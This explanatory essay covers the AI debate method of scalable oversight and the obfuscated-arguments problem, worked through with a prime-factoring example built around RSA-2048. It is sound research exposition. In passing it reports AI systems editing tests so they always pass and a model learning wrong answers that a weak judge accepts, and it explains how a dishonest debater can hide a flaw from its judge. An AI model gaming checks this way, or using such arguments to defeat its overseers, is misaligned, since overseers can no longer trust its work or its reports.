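# The factoring example: an argument known to be false whose flaw nobody can locate

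## What is a judge supposed to gain by following a dispute down to one step?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are better at a task than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be much weaker than either of them, decides which one won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method in which the systems play this game many times against copies of themselves and earn reward by winning. The hope is that honest play wins most often.

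AI systems learn largely from feedback on what they produce, and such a method is needed when people cannot reliably give that feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks to the system, and they can recognise success at others they cannot do themselves, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. But there are also tasks where they can do neither reliably. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the theory of debate, gives the example of drafting laws. Robert Moses held no elected office, yet he wrote New York State laws in which a few well-placed phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for them did not notice. To trust a law drafted by a language model, expert lawyers would have to check the entire text, and repeat this for every training example.

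Careless supervision also does harm. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured programming tasks, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass, and that some systems have gone on to behave dishonestly in areas unrelated to code. This is an instance of what researchers call scalable oversight, the general problem of getting accurate feedback on work that is too long or too difficult for the supervisor to check in full.

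### The game

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They choose their own answers and may give the same one. They then take turns making brief statements, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developers can use the opening answer without running the debate.

Irving and his colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali is ahead because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater lists everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the summer temperatures or the case for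 Hawaii. The debate follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and his colleagues argued that a single line, if two strong opponents choose it, is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game. This argument depends on their central claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

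Recent experiments give the game some support. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a smaller, weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher, which closed roughly 45% of the gap to training on the true answers. The critic needed a word limit, because the judge favoured length. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem.

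The results for judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates on unfamiliar scientific topics. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though a drop of that size could be due to chance.

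The judge in these experiments read the whole exchange, which was a few turns long. The experiments therefore show that criticism can help a judge, but they provide little evidence about arguments far too long for anyone to read. The theory of debate relies on a more structured procedure for those arguments.

### Splitting a claim until someone can check it

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a dispute might narrow in a code review. One AI system has written a large change to a program, and a second claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first traces the function through that input to show that the value is right. The second picks out one step of the trace, a call to a library, and says the library does not behave that way. The first cites the documentation, and the second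 answers that the production system runs a different version. A person can then settle the matter by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

In recursive debate, a debater defends a claim that is too big for the judge to check. The defender splits the claim into q smaller subclaims that together imply it, and the opponent names one as false. They repeat these steps on the named subclaim, and after d rounds the subclaim in dispute is small enough for the judge to check directly. This last subclaim is called a leaf, and the route to it from the main claim is the descent. The number q is the width of the argument and d is its depth. The defender wins if the leaf is true, and the opponent wins if it is false.

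Irving and colleagues gave an example with prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some limit. The judge can test a single number but has no time to test them all. There are 25 primes below 100, and a debater called Dishonest, who defends the false answer, says there are 26. Dishonest must now give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts have to add up to 26. The opponent, Honest, says which half is wrong, and Dishonest splits that half again. One possible course of the dispute is this:

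| Range in dispute | Dishonest's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50 to 99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75 to 99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88 to 99 | 3 | 2 |
| 88 to 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 to 93 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 alone | 1 | 0 |

After six splits, Dishonest is committed to saying that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and Honest wins. Apart from that one division, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up.

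Dishonest could choose where to put the extra prime but had to put it somewhere, and the same reasoning applies to every argument of this form. Suppose the main claim is false and each split is valid, meaning that the subclaims together imply the claim above them. Then at least one of the q subclaims is false, because if all of them were true, the main claim would be true too. The opponent names a false subclaim, which the defender then has to split. Repeating this d times produces an unbroken path of false claims from the main claim to a leaf. If the main claim is true and the defender has split it into true subclaims all the way down, the judge will reach a true leaf whichever subclaims the opponent names. With competent play on both sides, the judge can therefore decide the whole argument by checking one leaf.

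With a width of 10 and a depth of 6, the full argument has 10⁶, or a million, leaves, and the judge reads only one. If each leaf takes a minute to check, checking them all would take almost two years, working day and night. The defender also saves work, since it states only ten subclaims in each of six rounds, or 60 in all.

The judge does have to be satisfied that the splits on the path are valid. When the claims are counts, the judge can check a split by adding them up, but in ordinary language checking can be hard. *Debate update*, a report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between human players, describes dishonest players who made only true statements that together gave a false impression. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to let an honest player dispute the split itself, by contesting whether the statements supported the conclusion, as well as any of the statements.

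A judge can save this much reading without any descent if the defender writes out the whole argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which one side records every step of a computation and the other points to a single step as wrong. For a computation made of s elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. Most of those bits tell the judge where to look. The descent also saves the debaters work, which matters when the complete argument would be too long even for a powerful AI system to produce.

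### What the opponent has to know

A path of false claims must logically exist, but to follow it the opponent has to recognise a false subclaim at every level, and the rules don't help with that. In the table above this is easy, because Honest can count the primes below 100. If the limit is instead a number of 1,000 binary digits, the judge's work barely grows. It is about a thousand rounds of addition and one primality test, which a computer can do quickly. But Honest has to know which of two huge counts is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues could cite for counting primes exactly takes on the order of 2⁵⁰⁰ steps at this size, a 151-digit number of steps that no computer will ever carry out.

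Their main theorem avoids the difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. It replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one AI system may show it evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once found. If a second system may reply, the judge can settle still more questions, because the first system now needs a statement that survives every possible reply. As far as anyone knows, each additional turn extends the range of questions further. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only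 polynomially with the question's length, however long the computation runs. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The proof relies on the known fact that any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game in which two players take turns. A simple rule decides who has won, and the player arguing for "yes" can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes". The debaters play that game and the judge applies the rule. But the result holds for optimal play, and finding the best move may take more computation than any real system will have. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate (2023)* points out that the original definition limits the judge to polynomial time but sets no limit for the debaters.

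Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The more modest hope, as Barnes and Christiano later described it, was that a trained system might compactly represent a problem that would take exponentially many steps to explain in terms a person could follow, and that debate would let it unpack only the parts in dispute. By 2020 Barnes and Christiano had come to think this "overly optimistic" for debaters with limited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on prover-estimator debate, also call the assumption of debaters with unlimited computation too strong.

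Without that assumption, much depends on the particular opponent. Beth Barnes, who ran the debates with human players, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the other side was raising the relevant criticisms. Experiments with AI judges suggest the same. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic puzzles. A critic helped the weaker judge in three pairs, and in those three the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

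Even a critic of that kind might not be good enough for the descent. In those experiments it had to say whether an answer was wrong, but an opponent in a recursive debate must also say where the argument for it goes wrong. A debater with unlimited computation can do both, since it can check each subclaim separately. A debater with limited computation may have a quick and reliable way to show that the main claim is false that reveals nothing about the subclaims, which the defender chooses. In the factoring example, Dishonest claims that a large composite number has no factors and splits the claim into ranges. Honest knows that one of these subclaims is false but can't tell which, so it doesn't know which one the debate should follow.

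## How can a number be shown to have factors when nobody has found one?

Mathematicians can prove that a number has factors without finding any of them. For large numbers, proving that factors exist is far easier than finding them.

Here, a factor of a whole number N means a whole number other than 1 and N that divides N exactly. A composite number has at least one factor, and a prime has none. Factors come in pairs that multiply to N, and the smaller of a pair can't exceed √N. Trial division therefore tests whether N is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to √N. If none of these numbers divides N exactly, N is prime. The square root of 1357 is just under 37, so 35 divisions are enough to decide whether 1357 is prime.

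Trial division is hopeless for large numbers. Granville (2004), in *It is easy to determine whether a given integer is prime*, puts the worst case for a number N at about √N steps, so every two extra binary digits double the work. A number of 2,048 binary digits, a common size for encryption keys, has 617 decimal digits, and its square root is larger than 10³⁰⁸. A machine making a billion billion divisions every second since the Big Bang would have done fewer than 10³⁶. Dividing only by primes would reduce the work by a factor of about 700, which is far too little to help.

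### Fermat's test

A faster method is to check whether a number lacks a property that every prime has. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat discovered that if N is prime, then aᴺ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N, for every whole number a from 1 to N − 1. For example, if N = 7 and a = 2, then 2⁶ = 64 = 9 × 7 + 1.

An example with 7 shows why. Doubling the numbers 1 to 6 gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, which leave remainders 2, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5 on division by 7. These are the original six numbers in a different order, so the product of the doubled numbers leaves the same remainder as the product of the originals. The product of the doubled numbers is also 2⁶ times the product of the originals. Because 7 is prime and divides none of the numbers from 1 to 6, one can cancel the common product, so 2⁶ must leave remainder 1. The same reasoning works for any prime N and any a below it. If N is composite,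 the cancelling step fails because some of the numbers below N share factors with it, so the remainder need not be 1.

This gives a test that uses a whole number a between 1 and N, called the base. If dividing aᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder other than 1, that proves N is composite.

For N = 1357 and a = 2, the number to calculate is the remainder of 2¹³⁵⁶. Written out, 2¹³⁵⁶ has 409 digits, but nobody has to write it out. It is enough to square repeatedly and keep only the remainder each time:

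| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 1357 |
|---|---|
| 2⁴ | 16 |
| 2⁸ | 256 |
| 2¹⁶ | 400 |
| 2³² | 1231 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 949 |
| 2¹²⁸ | 910 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 330 |
| 2⁵¹² | 340 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 255 |

Each remainder comes from squaring the one above it. For example, 256² is 65,536, which is 48 × 1357 with 400 left over. Since 1356 = 1024 + 256 + 64 + 8 + 4, the remaining task is to multiply the five matching remainders, again reducing after every step:

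- 255 × 330 leaves 16
- 16 × 949 leaves 257
- 257 × 256 leaves 656
- 656 × 16 leaves 997

The final remainder is 997, so 1357 is composite.

The calculation took ten squarings and four multiplications, and no factor appears anywhere in it. It shows that some number from 2 to 36 divides 1357, but not which one. Trial division would quickly find the divisor of a number this small. For a number of 2,048 binary digits, trial division is infeasible, but the same method needs at most about 4,100 multiplications, which a computer finishes in well under a second.

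### Composite numbers that pass

A remainder of 1 doesn't prove that N is prime. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, but it passes the test with base 2. Base 3 leaves a remainder of 56, which proves that 341 is composite. Granville asks whether there is always some base that proves a composite number composite in this way, and the answer is in effect no. The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 for every base a that shares no factor with 561. The other bases do prove it composite, but finding one amounts to finding a factor, and a random choice almost never does that when all the factors of N are large. Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers. The next two are 1105 and 1729, and there are infinitely many.

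The Miller–Rabin test deals with them by using a second property of primes. If N is prime and b² leaves remainder 1, then b itself must leave either 1 or N − 1. This is because b² − 1 equals (b − 1)(b + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the two parts. Composite numbers can break this rule. On division by 15, for example, 4² leaves 1. For an odd number N, the test runs as follows:

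1. Halve N − 1 until the result is an odd number, u, and count the halvings, t.
2. Pick a base a at random from 1 to N − 1 and calculate the remainder of aᵘ.
3. If it is 1 or N − 1, this base shows nothing. Try another.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder up to t − 1 times, reducing each time. If N − 1 appears, this base shows nothing either.
5. If N − 1 never appears, N is composite, and a is a witness to that.

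If N is prime and N − 1 = 2ᵗu with u odd, squaring aᵘ t times gives aᴺ⁻¹, whose remainder on division by N is 1 by Fermat's theorem. Any remainder just before the first 1 must be N − 1. For N = 561 and a = 2, u is 35 and t is 4. The remainder of 2³⁵ is 263, and three squarings give 166, 67 and 1. The remainder before the 1 is 67 rather than 560, so 561 is composite.

In this case the proof also reveals the factors. Since 67² leaves remainder 1, 561 divides 66 × 68, though it divides neither 66 nor 68. It must therefore share a factor with each, and these are 33 with 66 and 17 with 68. Granville shows that this works whenever someone finds such an unexpected square root of 1, and Euclid's method extracts the shared factors quickly. But the sequence must reach 1, which is rare for most composite numbers. With 1357, only four of the 1,356 possible bases leave remainder 1 in Fermat's test: 1,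 530, 827 and 1356. For the product of two large primes chosen at random, the chance of picking such a base is negligible. The test usually leaves some other remainder, like the 997 in the calculation above, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover a factor from it.

### Which way the test can err

Lenstra's *Primality testing* gives Michael Rabin's result that at least three quarters of the possible bases are witnesses for any odd composite number. Such a number therefore passes one round with a probability of at most 1/4, and m independent rounds with a probability of at most 1/4ᵐ, which is less than one in a trillion for twenty rounds. For small numbers, a few fixed bases are enough. Lenstra cites a computer search in which 3,215,031,751 was the only odd composite number below 25 billion with no witness among 2, 3, 5 and 7.

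The test can err only by calling a composite number prime. A prime never has a witness, so finding one proves that the number is composite. If the test finds none, the number may still be composite, because the bases tried may not have included a witness. Granville calls numbers that pass a hundred rounds "industrial strength primes".

For Honest, only the verdict "composite" matters. Finding a witness may take some luck, but anyone can check it by repeating the calculation with the same base. That calculation is a short, complete mathematical proof that the number is composite.

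A test that doesn't rely on chance took longer to find. Gary Miller's original version tried every base up to a limit that grows with the square of the number of digits in N, but it was guaranteed to work only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, was true. According to ACM SIGACT's *2006 Gödel Prize* citation, every polynomial-time test known before 2002 relied on either chance or this hypothesis. That year Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena announced a test that needs neither, now known as AKS after their initials.

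*PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004) starts from a version of Fermat's theorem for polynomials. If a shares no factor with N, then N is prime exactly when (X + a)ᴺ and Xᴺ + a have the same coefficients, apart from multiples of N. This rule has no exceptions like the Carmichael numbers, but comparing the coefficients directly would take about N steps. The paper's test, known as AKS, therefore treats Xʳ as 1 for a suitably small number r, which leaves only r coefficients to compare. The test first checks that N is not a power of a smaller number and has no factor up to r, then compares the shortened polynomials for a limited range of values of a. Agrawal and his colleagues proved that only a prime passes all these checks. A number that fails at the last stage is again proved composite without a factor being found.

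The running time of AKS grows roughly as the 7.5th power of the number of digits, so doubling the length of N makes the test about 180 times slower. A later variant by Lenstra and Carl Pomerance reduces the power to 6. Granville reported in 2004 that no program based on these methods came close to handling the 10,000-digit numbers that other methods could already prove prime. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Miller's version had to assume. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Datta reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) that one team of mathematicians compressed it to about 76,000 lines and said it was correct.

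### Knowing that a factor exists and having one

The more familiar way to prove a number composite is to factor it. At a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society, F. N. Cole silently multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the blackboard to get 2⁶⁷ − 1. The audience could check the result easily, but finding the two factors had taken Cole, by his own account, "three years of Sundays". A witness is just as convincing and much easier to find. Lenstra mentions a Fermat number, which is a number of the form 2ᵐ + 1 where m is a power of 2. Mathematicians had proved it composite by raising 3 to a large power and looking at the remainder, but at the time nobody knew any of its factors.

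A computer will normally find a witness for a composite number of 2,048 binary digits within seconds, but no efficient algorithm for finding a factor on a non-quantum computer is publicly known. The widely used encryption system RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, since anyone who can factor the number in a public key can work out the secret key.

The word "publicly" is needed because a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed in December 2026 that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the affected systems, so it is unclear whether factoring is involved. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

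Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Lenstra observes that the only evidence is that generations of mathematicians have failed to find an efficient method. Granville points out that an efficient method must exist if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most researchers think P = NP is false, but this has not been proved either.

The difficulty of factoring also depends on what counts as a step. *Factoring numbers in O(log n) arithmetic steps* (Shamir, 1977) gives a method in which the number of additions, multiplications and divisions grows only in proportion to the number of digits in N. But the numbers in the calculation can have around N² digits, too many for any computer to store if N has 2,048 binary digits. An efficient method has to limit the number of operations on single digits, as the witness test does.

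Logicians have found another link between the two problems. Any proof that AKS is correct must show that every number the test reports as composite has a factor. If S¹₂, a weak formal theory of arithmetic, proves that something easy to check always exists, then there is an efficient algorithm for finding it. Fleming, Grosser and colleagues (2026) recall in *Provable Reductions in TFNP* that if S¹₂ could prove AKS correct, there would therefore be an efficient algorithm for factoring. So unless factoring is easy, any proof that AKS is correct must use stronger reasoning than S¹₂ allows.

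In a debate about factors, it is easy to determine whether N has any, but it can be hard to determine whether it has one between two given limits. A witness that proves N has factors doesn't show whether any of them lie between those limits.

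## How does the factoring example go, step by step?

Fermat's test with base 2 proves that 1357 has a factor but gives no hint of what it is. Suppose that Honest knows only this much, and that Dishonest defends the false answer, that 1357 has no factors. The square root of 1357 is about 36.8, so if there is any factor at all, there must be one from 2 to 36. Dishonest splits these numbers into seven subranges and claims that none of them contains a factor:

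| Subrange | Primes in it | Claim that it contains no factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 2, 3, 5 | true |
| 7 to 11 | 7, 11 | true |
| 12 to 16 | 13 | true |
| 17 to 21 | 17, 19 | true |
| 22 to 26 | 23 | false |
| 27 to 31 | 29, 31 | true |
| 32 to 36 | none | true |

Since 1357 = 23 × 59, the subclaim about 22 to 26 is false and the other six are true. Barnes and Christiano gave honest players the right to dispute a split, but that doesn't help Honest here because the split is valid. Each subrange begins where the previous one ends, so if all seven subclaims were true, 1357 would have no factors. The judge can confirm this by reading the endpoints. Honest therefore has to name one of the seven subclaims.

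If Honest names 22 to 26, Dishonest splits that range into five subclaims about single numbers. Dividing 1357 by 22, 23, 24, 25 and 26 leaves remainders of 15, 0, 13, 7 and 5. Honest names 23, the judge does the division, and Dishonest loses. But if Honest names 12 to 16, all five subclaims are true. Whichever number Honest picks next, the judge finds a remainder other than 0, and Dishonest wins despite defending a false answer.

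Honest can easily avoid this mistake when N is 1357, because dividing by the primes in order finds the factor 23 on the ninth try, and Honest can do that before the debate starts. The problem arises when N is so large that Honest can't search for a factor but can still prove in under a second that one exists.

### How many of the subclaims are false

Suppose N is the product of two large primes, p < r, that neither debater knows. (The larger prime is r because q already stands for the width of a split.) The only prime factors of N are then p, which is below √N, and r, which is above it.

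If Dishonest's range stops at √N, p is the only factor in it. The subranges don't overlap, so p falls in exactly one of them and exactly one subclaim is false, no matter how many subclaims Dishonest makes. If the range runs to N, it also contains r. Then two subclaims are false if p and r fall in different subranges, and one is false if they fall in the same subrange.

A number with more factors would make things easier for Honest. For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and all three primes are below its square root, which is just under 24. As many as three subclaims can therefore be false, and anyone who tries small numbers soon finds one. With two large primes, Dishonest has to make only one false statement, and trying small numbers won't reveal it.

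### Splitting the range again and again

A larger number takes more levels. Take 4,294,967,297, which is 2³² + 1. A computer can factor it at once, but it would take most people a long time by hand. Fermat's test with base 3 proves that it is composite. Its square root is just above 65,536, which is 16⁴. Dishonest can therefore split the range from 2 to 65,536 into sixteen subranges, split whichever one Honest names into sixteen again, and arrive at single numbers after four splits. One of the factors is 641. If Honest knew that, the descent would go as follows:

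| Range in dispute | Part that Honest names | Its place among the sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 65,536 | 2 to 4,096 | 1st |
| 2 to 4,096 | 513 to 768 | 3rd |
| 513 to 768 | 641 to 656 | 9th |
| 641 to 656 | 641 | 1st |

The judge divides by 641, gets exactly 6,700,417, and Honest wins.

The complete argument would contain 69,904 claims, including the main one. Only five are false: the main claim and one at each of the four levels below it. All but one of the 65,535 leaves are true. An opponent that picks the wrong subrange even once can reach only true claims afterwards, since it may only dispute parts of the subrange it has already named.

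Honest starts out certain that the main claim is false because of Fermat's test, but the test doesn't show which subclaim is false. If Honest doesn't know the factor and the sixteen subranges seem equally likely to contain it, the subclaim Honest names has only a one in sixteen chance of being false.

Dishonest doesn't need to know the factor either. To split a range, it only has to list endpoints, which is equally easy whether or not the range contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can find the step where the argument goes wrong.

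### One cut through RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano described the example in 2020 using a single cut. Their question was whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. They credited Geoffrey Irving and others with pointing out years earlier that the best play in a debate may be too hard to compute.

RSA-2048 is a number of 2,048 binary digits that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge in 2001, with a prize of $200,000 for its two prime factors. The company generated its challenge numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so that no record of the primes would remain. The contest closed in 2007 with the prize unclaimed. In November 2026 Elon Musk said he had heard that an AI laboratory might have broken 2048-bit RSA. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, no laboratory has publicly demonstrated this. If somebody factors RSA-2048, the example can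 use a longer number, unless the new method is fast enough for longer numbers too.

In this version Honest makes an argument too. Honest runs a primality test, reports that RSA-2048 is composite, and supports the test with two subclaims. One is that a certain lemma is true, and the other is that this lemma makes the test reliable whenever it identifies a number as composite. Dishonest picks a number X and also makes two subclaims:

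1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

Honest can only reply that at least one of these claims must be wrong, without knowing which. If Honest could always tell which, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

Dishonest can give the same reply to Honest's argument, insisting that some step must be wrong but admitting that it can't say which. If the debaters keep expanding either argument, they arrive at a small statement that one of them calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That statement is always correct in Honest's argument and almost always correct in Dishonest's, where it is wrong only in the rare case that the debate lands on a factor. Barnes and Christiano offered the example as a simple illustration and did not expect this particular argument to defeat debate.

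The debate rules let Honest express its position in numbers. Debaters could state a probability for each subclaim, assuming the defender's earlier subclaims were true. Suppose that exactly one of two subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Honest gives subclaim 1 a probability of 1/2 and, assuming subclaim 1 is true, gives subclaim 2 a probability of 0. For seven subclaims, again with exactly one false and each equally likely to be the false one, the probabilities would be 6/7, 5/6, 4/5, 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0.

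These numbers describe exactly what Honest believes, but they don't locate the factor. The last subclaim gets a 0 only because it comes last, so a different one would get the 0 if Dishonest listed the subranges in reverse. Barnes and Christiano reported that their latest rules included this device and still did not solve the problem.

### Why the range should stop at √N

Honest can still name a false subclaim when the whole range is cut only once, at X, because it only has to compare X² with N. If X is below √N, the larger factor r is above X, so the subclaim that no factor is greater than X is false. If X is above √N, the smaller factor p is below X, so the subclaim that no factor is less than X is false. For N = 1357 and X = 30, X² is 900, so some factor must be greater than 30, and 59 is. For X = 40, X² is 1600, so some factor must be less than 40, and 23 is.

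A footnote in Barnes and Christiano's account says Dishonest should choose X so that, as far as the debaters can tell, N is about as likely to have no factor below X as to have none above it. But for every X in the range, one of these probabilities is 0, so they can be equal only if both are 0. This happens when X is so close to √N that p is certainly below it and r certainly above it. Both subclaims are then false, and Honest can name either.

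Honest's advantage doesn't last. Suppose X is below √N and Honest disputes the claim that no factor is greater than X. Dishonest can then make the next cut at a number Y above √N. The larger factor could be on either side of Y, and the smaller one could be on either side of X, so Honest no longer knows which part to name.

Dishonest can also remove the advantage at the start by ending the range at √N. The argument is still valid, because the smaller factor is always in that range. The two subclaims are now that N has no factor from 2 to X and that it has none between X and √N. Exactly one of them is false, and comparing X² with N doesn't show which. The footnote's condition also makes sense for this range. Dishonest should choose X so that p is equally likely to be below or above it.

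### Many intervals instead of one cut

Later versions use many intervals. In the 2024 paper *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the dishonest debater divides the numbers from 1 to N into t intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a prime factor of N.

The essay models the debaters' abilities as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a question in one step with yes, no or "I don't know". For the intervals in this example, the oracle always answers "I don't know", but Dishonest reports "no factor" each time. Dishonest is therefore lying mainly about what it knows, since its statements about N are guesses and all but one or two are right.

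The essay also describes how this affects the number of steps in a two-level debate. If t is 1,000, the descent takes 2,000 steps instead of a million, but only if the opponent can recognise the wrong interval. Otherwise, every interval has to be checked, which takes a million steps again.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues continue the splitting through further levels in their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, revised in July 2026. Their N is the product of two randomly chosen primes of equal length. Dishonest divides the numbers from 1 to N into q intervals, then divides whichever interval Honest names into q smaller ones, and so on.

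Just before the example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an obfuscated argument as one in which only one of the q answers is wrong. Intervals from 1 to N can produce two wrong answers, as the earlier essay notes. If the range stops at √N, only one answer is wrong, and the example fits their description.

### Where the cuts have to fall

Neither version specifies how wide the intervals should be. The simplest choice is to make them equally wide, but then for a long time Honest would know which interval to name.

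Let N be RSA-2048, which is about 2.52 × 10⁶¹⁶. If Dishonest divides the numbers from 1 to N into a thousand equal intervals, each is about 2.52 × 10⁶¹³ wide. Suppose the debaters know that both primes have 1,024 binary digits, half as many as N. Both primes are then below 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so they are in the first interval, and Honest names it. Dishonest divides that interval into a thousand equal parts, and both primes are again in the first part.

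This happens 102 times in a row. At the 103rd split, the intervals are about 2.52 × 10³⁰⁷ wide, and each prime is in the sixth, seventh or eighth interval. From then on, Honest has almost no information to use.

Equal intervals from 1 to N therefore only postpone the difficulty. Dishonest can avoid the delay by placing the cuts so that p is about equally likely to be in each subrange. Barnes and Christiano intended this for a single X, and the same idea extends to many subranges. According to a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an obfuscated argument has to spread the probability of error over many leaves, which happens to be easy with primes.

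The seven subranges for 1357 don't meet this condition. The smallest factor of a composite number is always prime, because if it had a smaller factor, that would also be a factor of the original number. There are three primes from 2 to 6 and none from 32 to 36. Honest can therefore rule out the last subrange without any division, and has more reason to search the first.

Primes are spread more evenly among very large numbers. Near 10³⁰⁸, about one number in 710 is prime, and this proportion changes so slowly that subranges of equal width contain nearly equal numbers of primes. Once Dishonest has narrowed the range to plausible values of p, cutting it at equal distances works well.

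### The size of the argument for RSA-2048

If both primes of RSA-2048 have 1,024 binary digits, Dishonest can narrow the range for the smaller prime, p. The larger prime is below 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.80 × 10³⁰⁸, so p must be greater than N divided by that number, which is about 1.40 × 10³⁰⁸. It must also be less than √N, which is about 1.59 × 10³⁰⁸. About 1.86 × 10³⁰⁷ whole numbers lie between these limits, and about one in 710 of them is prime, so p is one of about 2.6 × 10³⁰⁴ primes, or slightly more than 2¹⁰¹¹.

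Dishonest's claim about the window is false. To keep the argument valid, Dishonest must also claim that N has no factor below the window. This second claim is true if the assumption about the primes is right, so Honest has no reason to dispute it.

Suppose that the judge can check a leaf of up to a million numbers by dividing N by each of them in turn, which takes a computer a few seconds. If Dishonest halves the window at every level, it takes 1,001 levels to reach leaves of that size, and each leaf then contains about 870,000 numbers. Wider splits need fewer levels, but Dishonest has to state more subclaims:

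| Subclaims per split | Levels | Subclaims stated in one descent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,001 | 2,002 |
| 10 | 302 | 3,020 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 101,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 51 | 51,000,000 |

A computer can therefore easily carry out a single descent. With halving, Dishonest states about 2,000 subclaims, each needing only two 309-digit endpoints. The full tree, however, has 2¹⁰⁰¹ leaves (a 302-digit number), and only one contains p. Across all levels, the tree has about 4 × 10³⁰¹ claims, of which 1,002 are false.

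These figures hardly depend on the assumption about the length of the primes. If the debaters know only that p is less than √N, Dishonest has to halve the range from 2 to √N, which takes 1,004 levels instead of 1,001. Letting the judge check a billion numbers per leaf instead of a million shortens the descent by only ten levels.

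## How hard is it to find the false subrange?

Naming the false subrange at every level is about as hard as factoring N, because anyone who can do one can do the other.

Suppose somebody writes a program that takes a range containing p, cut in two, and always names the part that p is in. Call this program the guide. Anyone who has it can factor N by starting with the range from 2 to √N, keeping the half that the guide names, and cutting that half again. For 1357 this takes five answers:

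| Range | Halves | Half with the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 36 | 2 to 19, 20 to 36 | 20 to 36 |
| 20 to 36 | 20 to 28, 29 to 36 | 20 to 28 |
| 20 to 28 | 20 to 24, 25 to 28 | 20 to 24 |
| 20 to 24 | 20 to 22, 23 to 24 | 23 to 24 |
| 23 to 24 | 23, 24 | 23 |

Finding a factor of a number with 2,048 bits (binary digits) by repeated halving takes about 1,024 answers from the guide. If each answer took a second, RSA-2048 would be factored in about 17 minutes. Splitting the range into sixteen parts instead of two reduces the number of answers to about 256, because choosing one part of sixteen narrows the range as much as four halvings.

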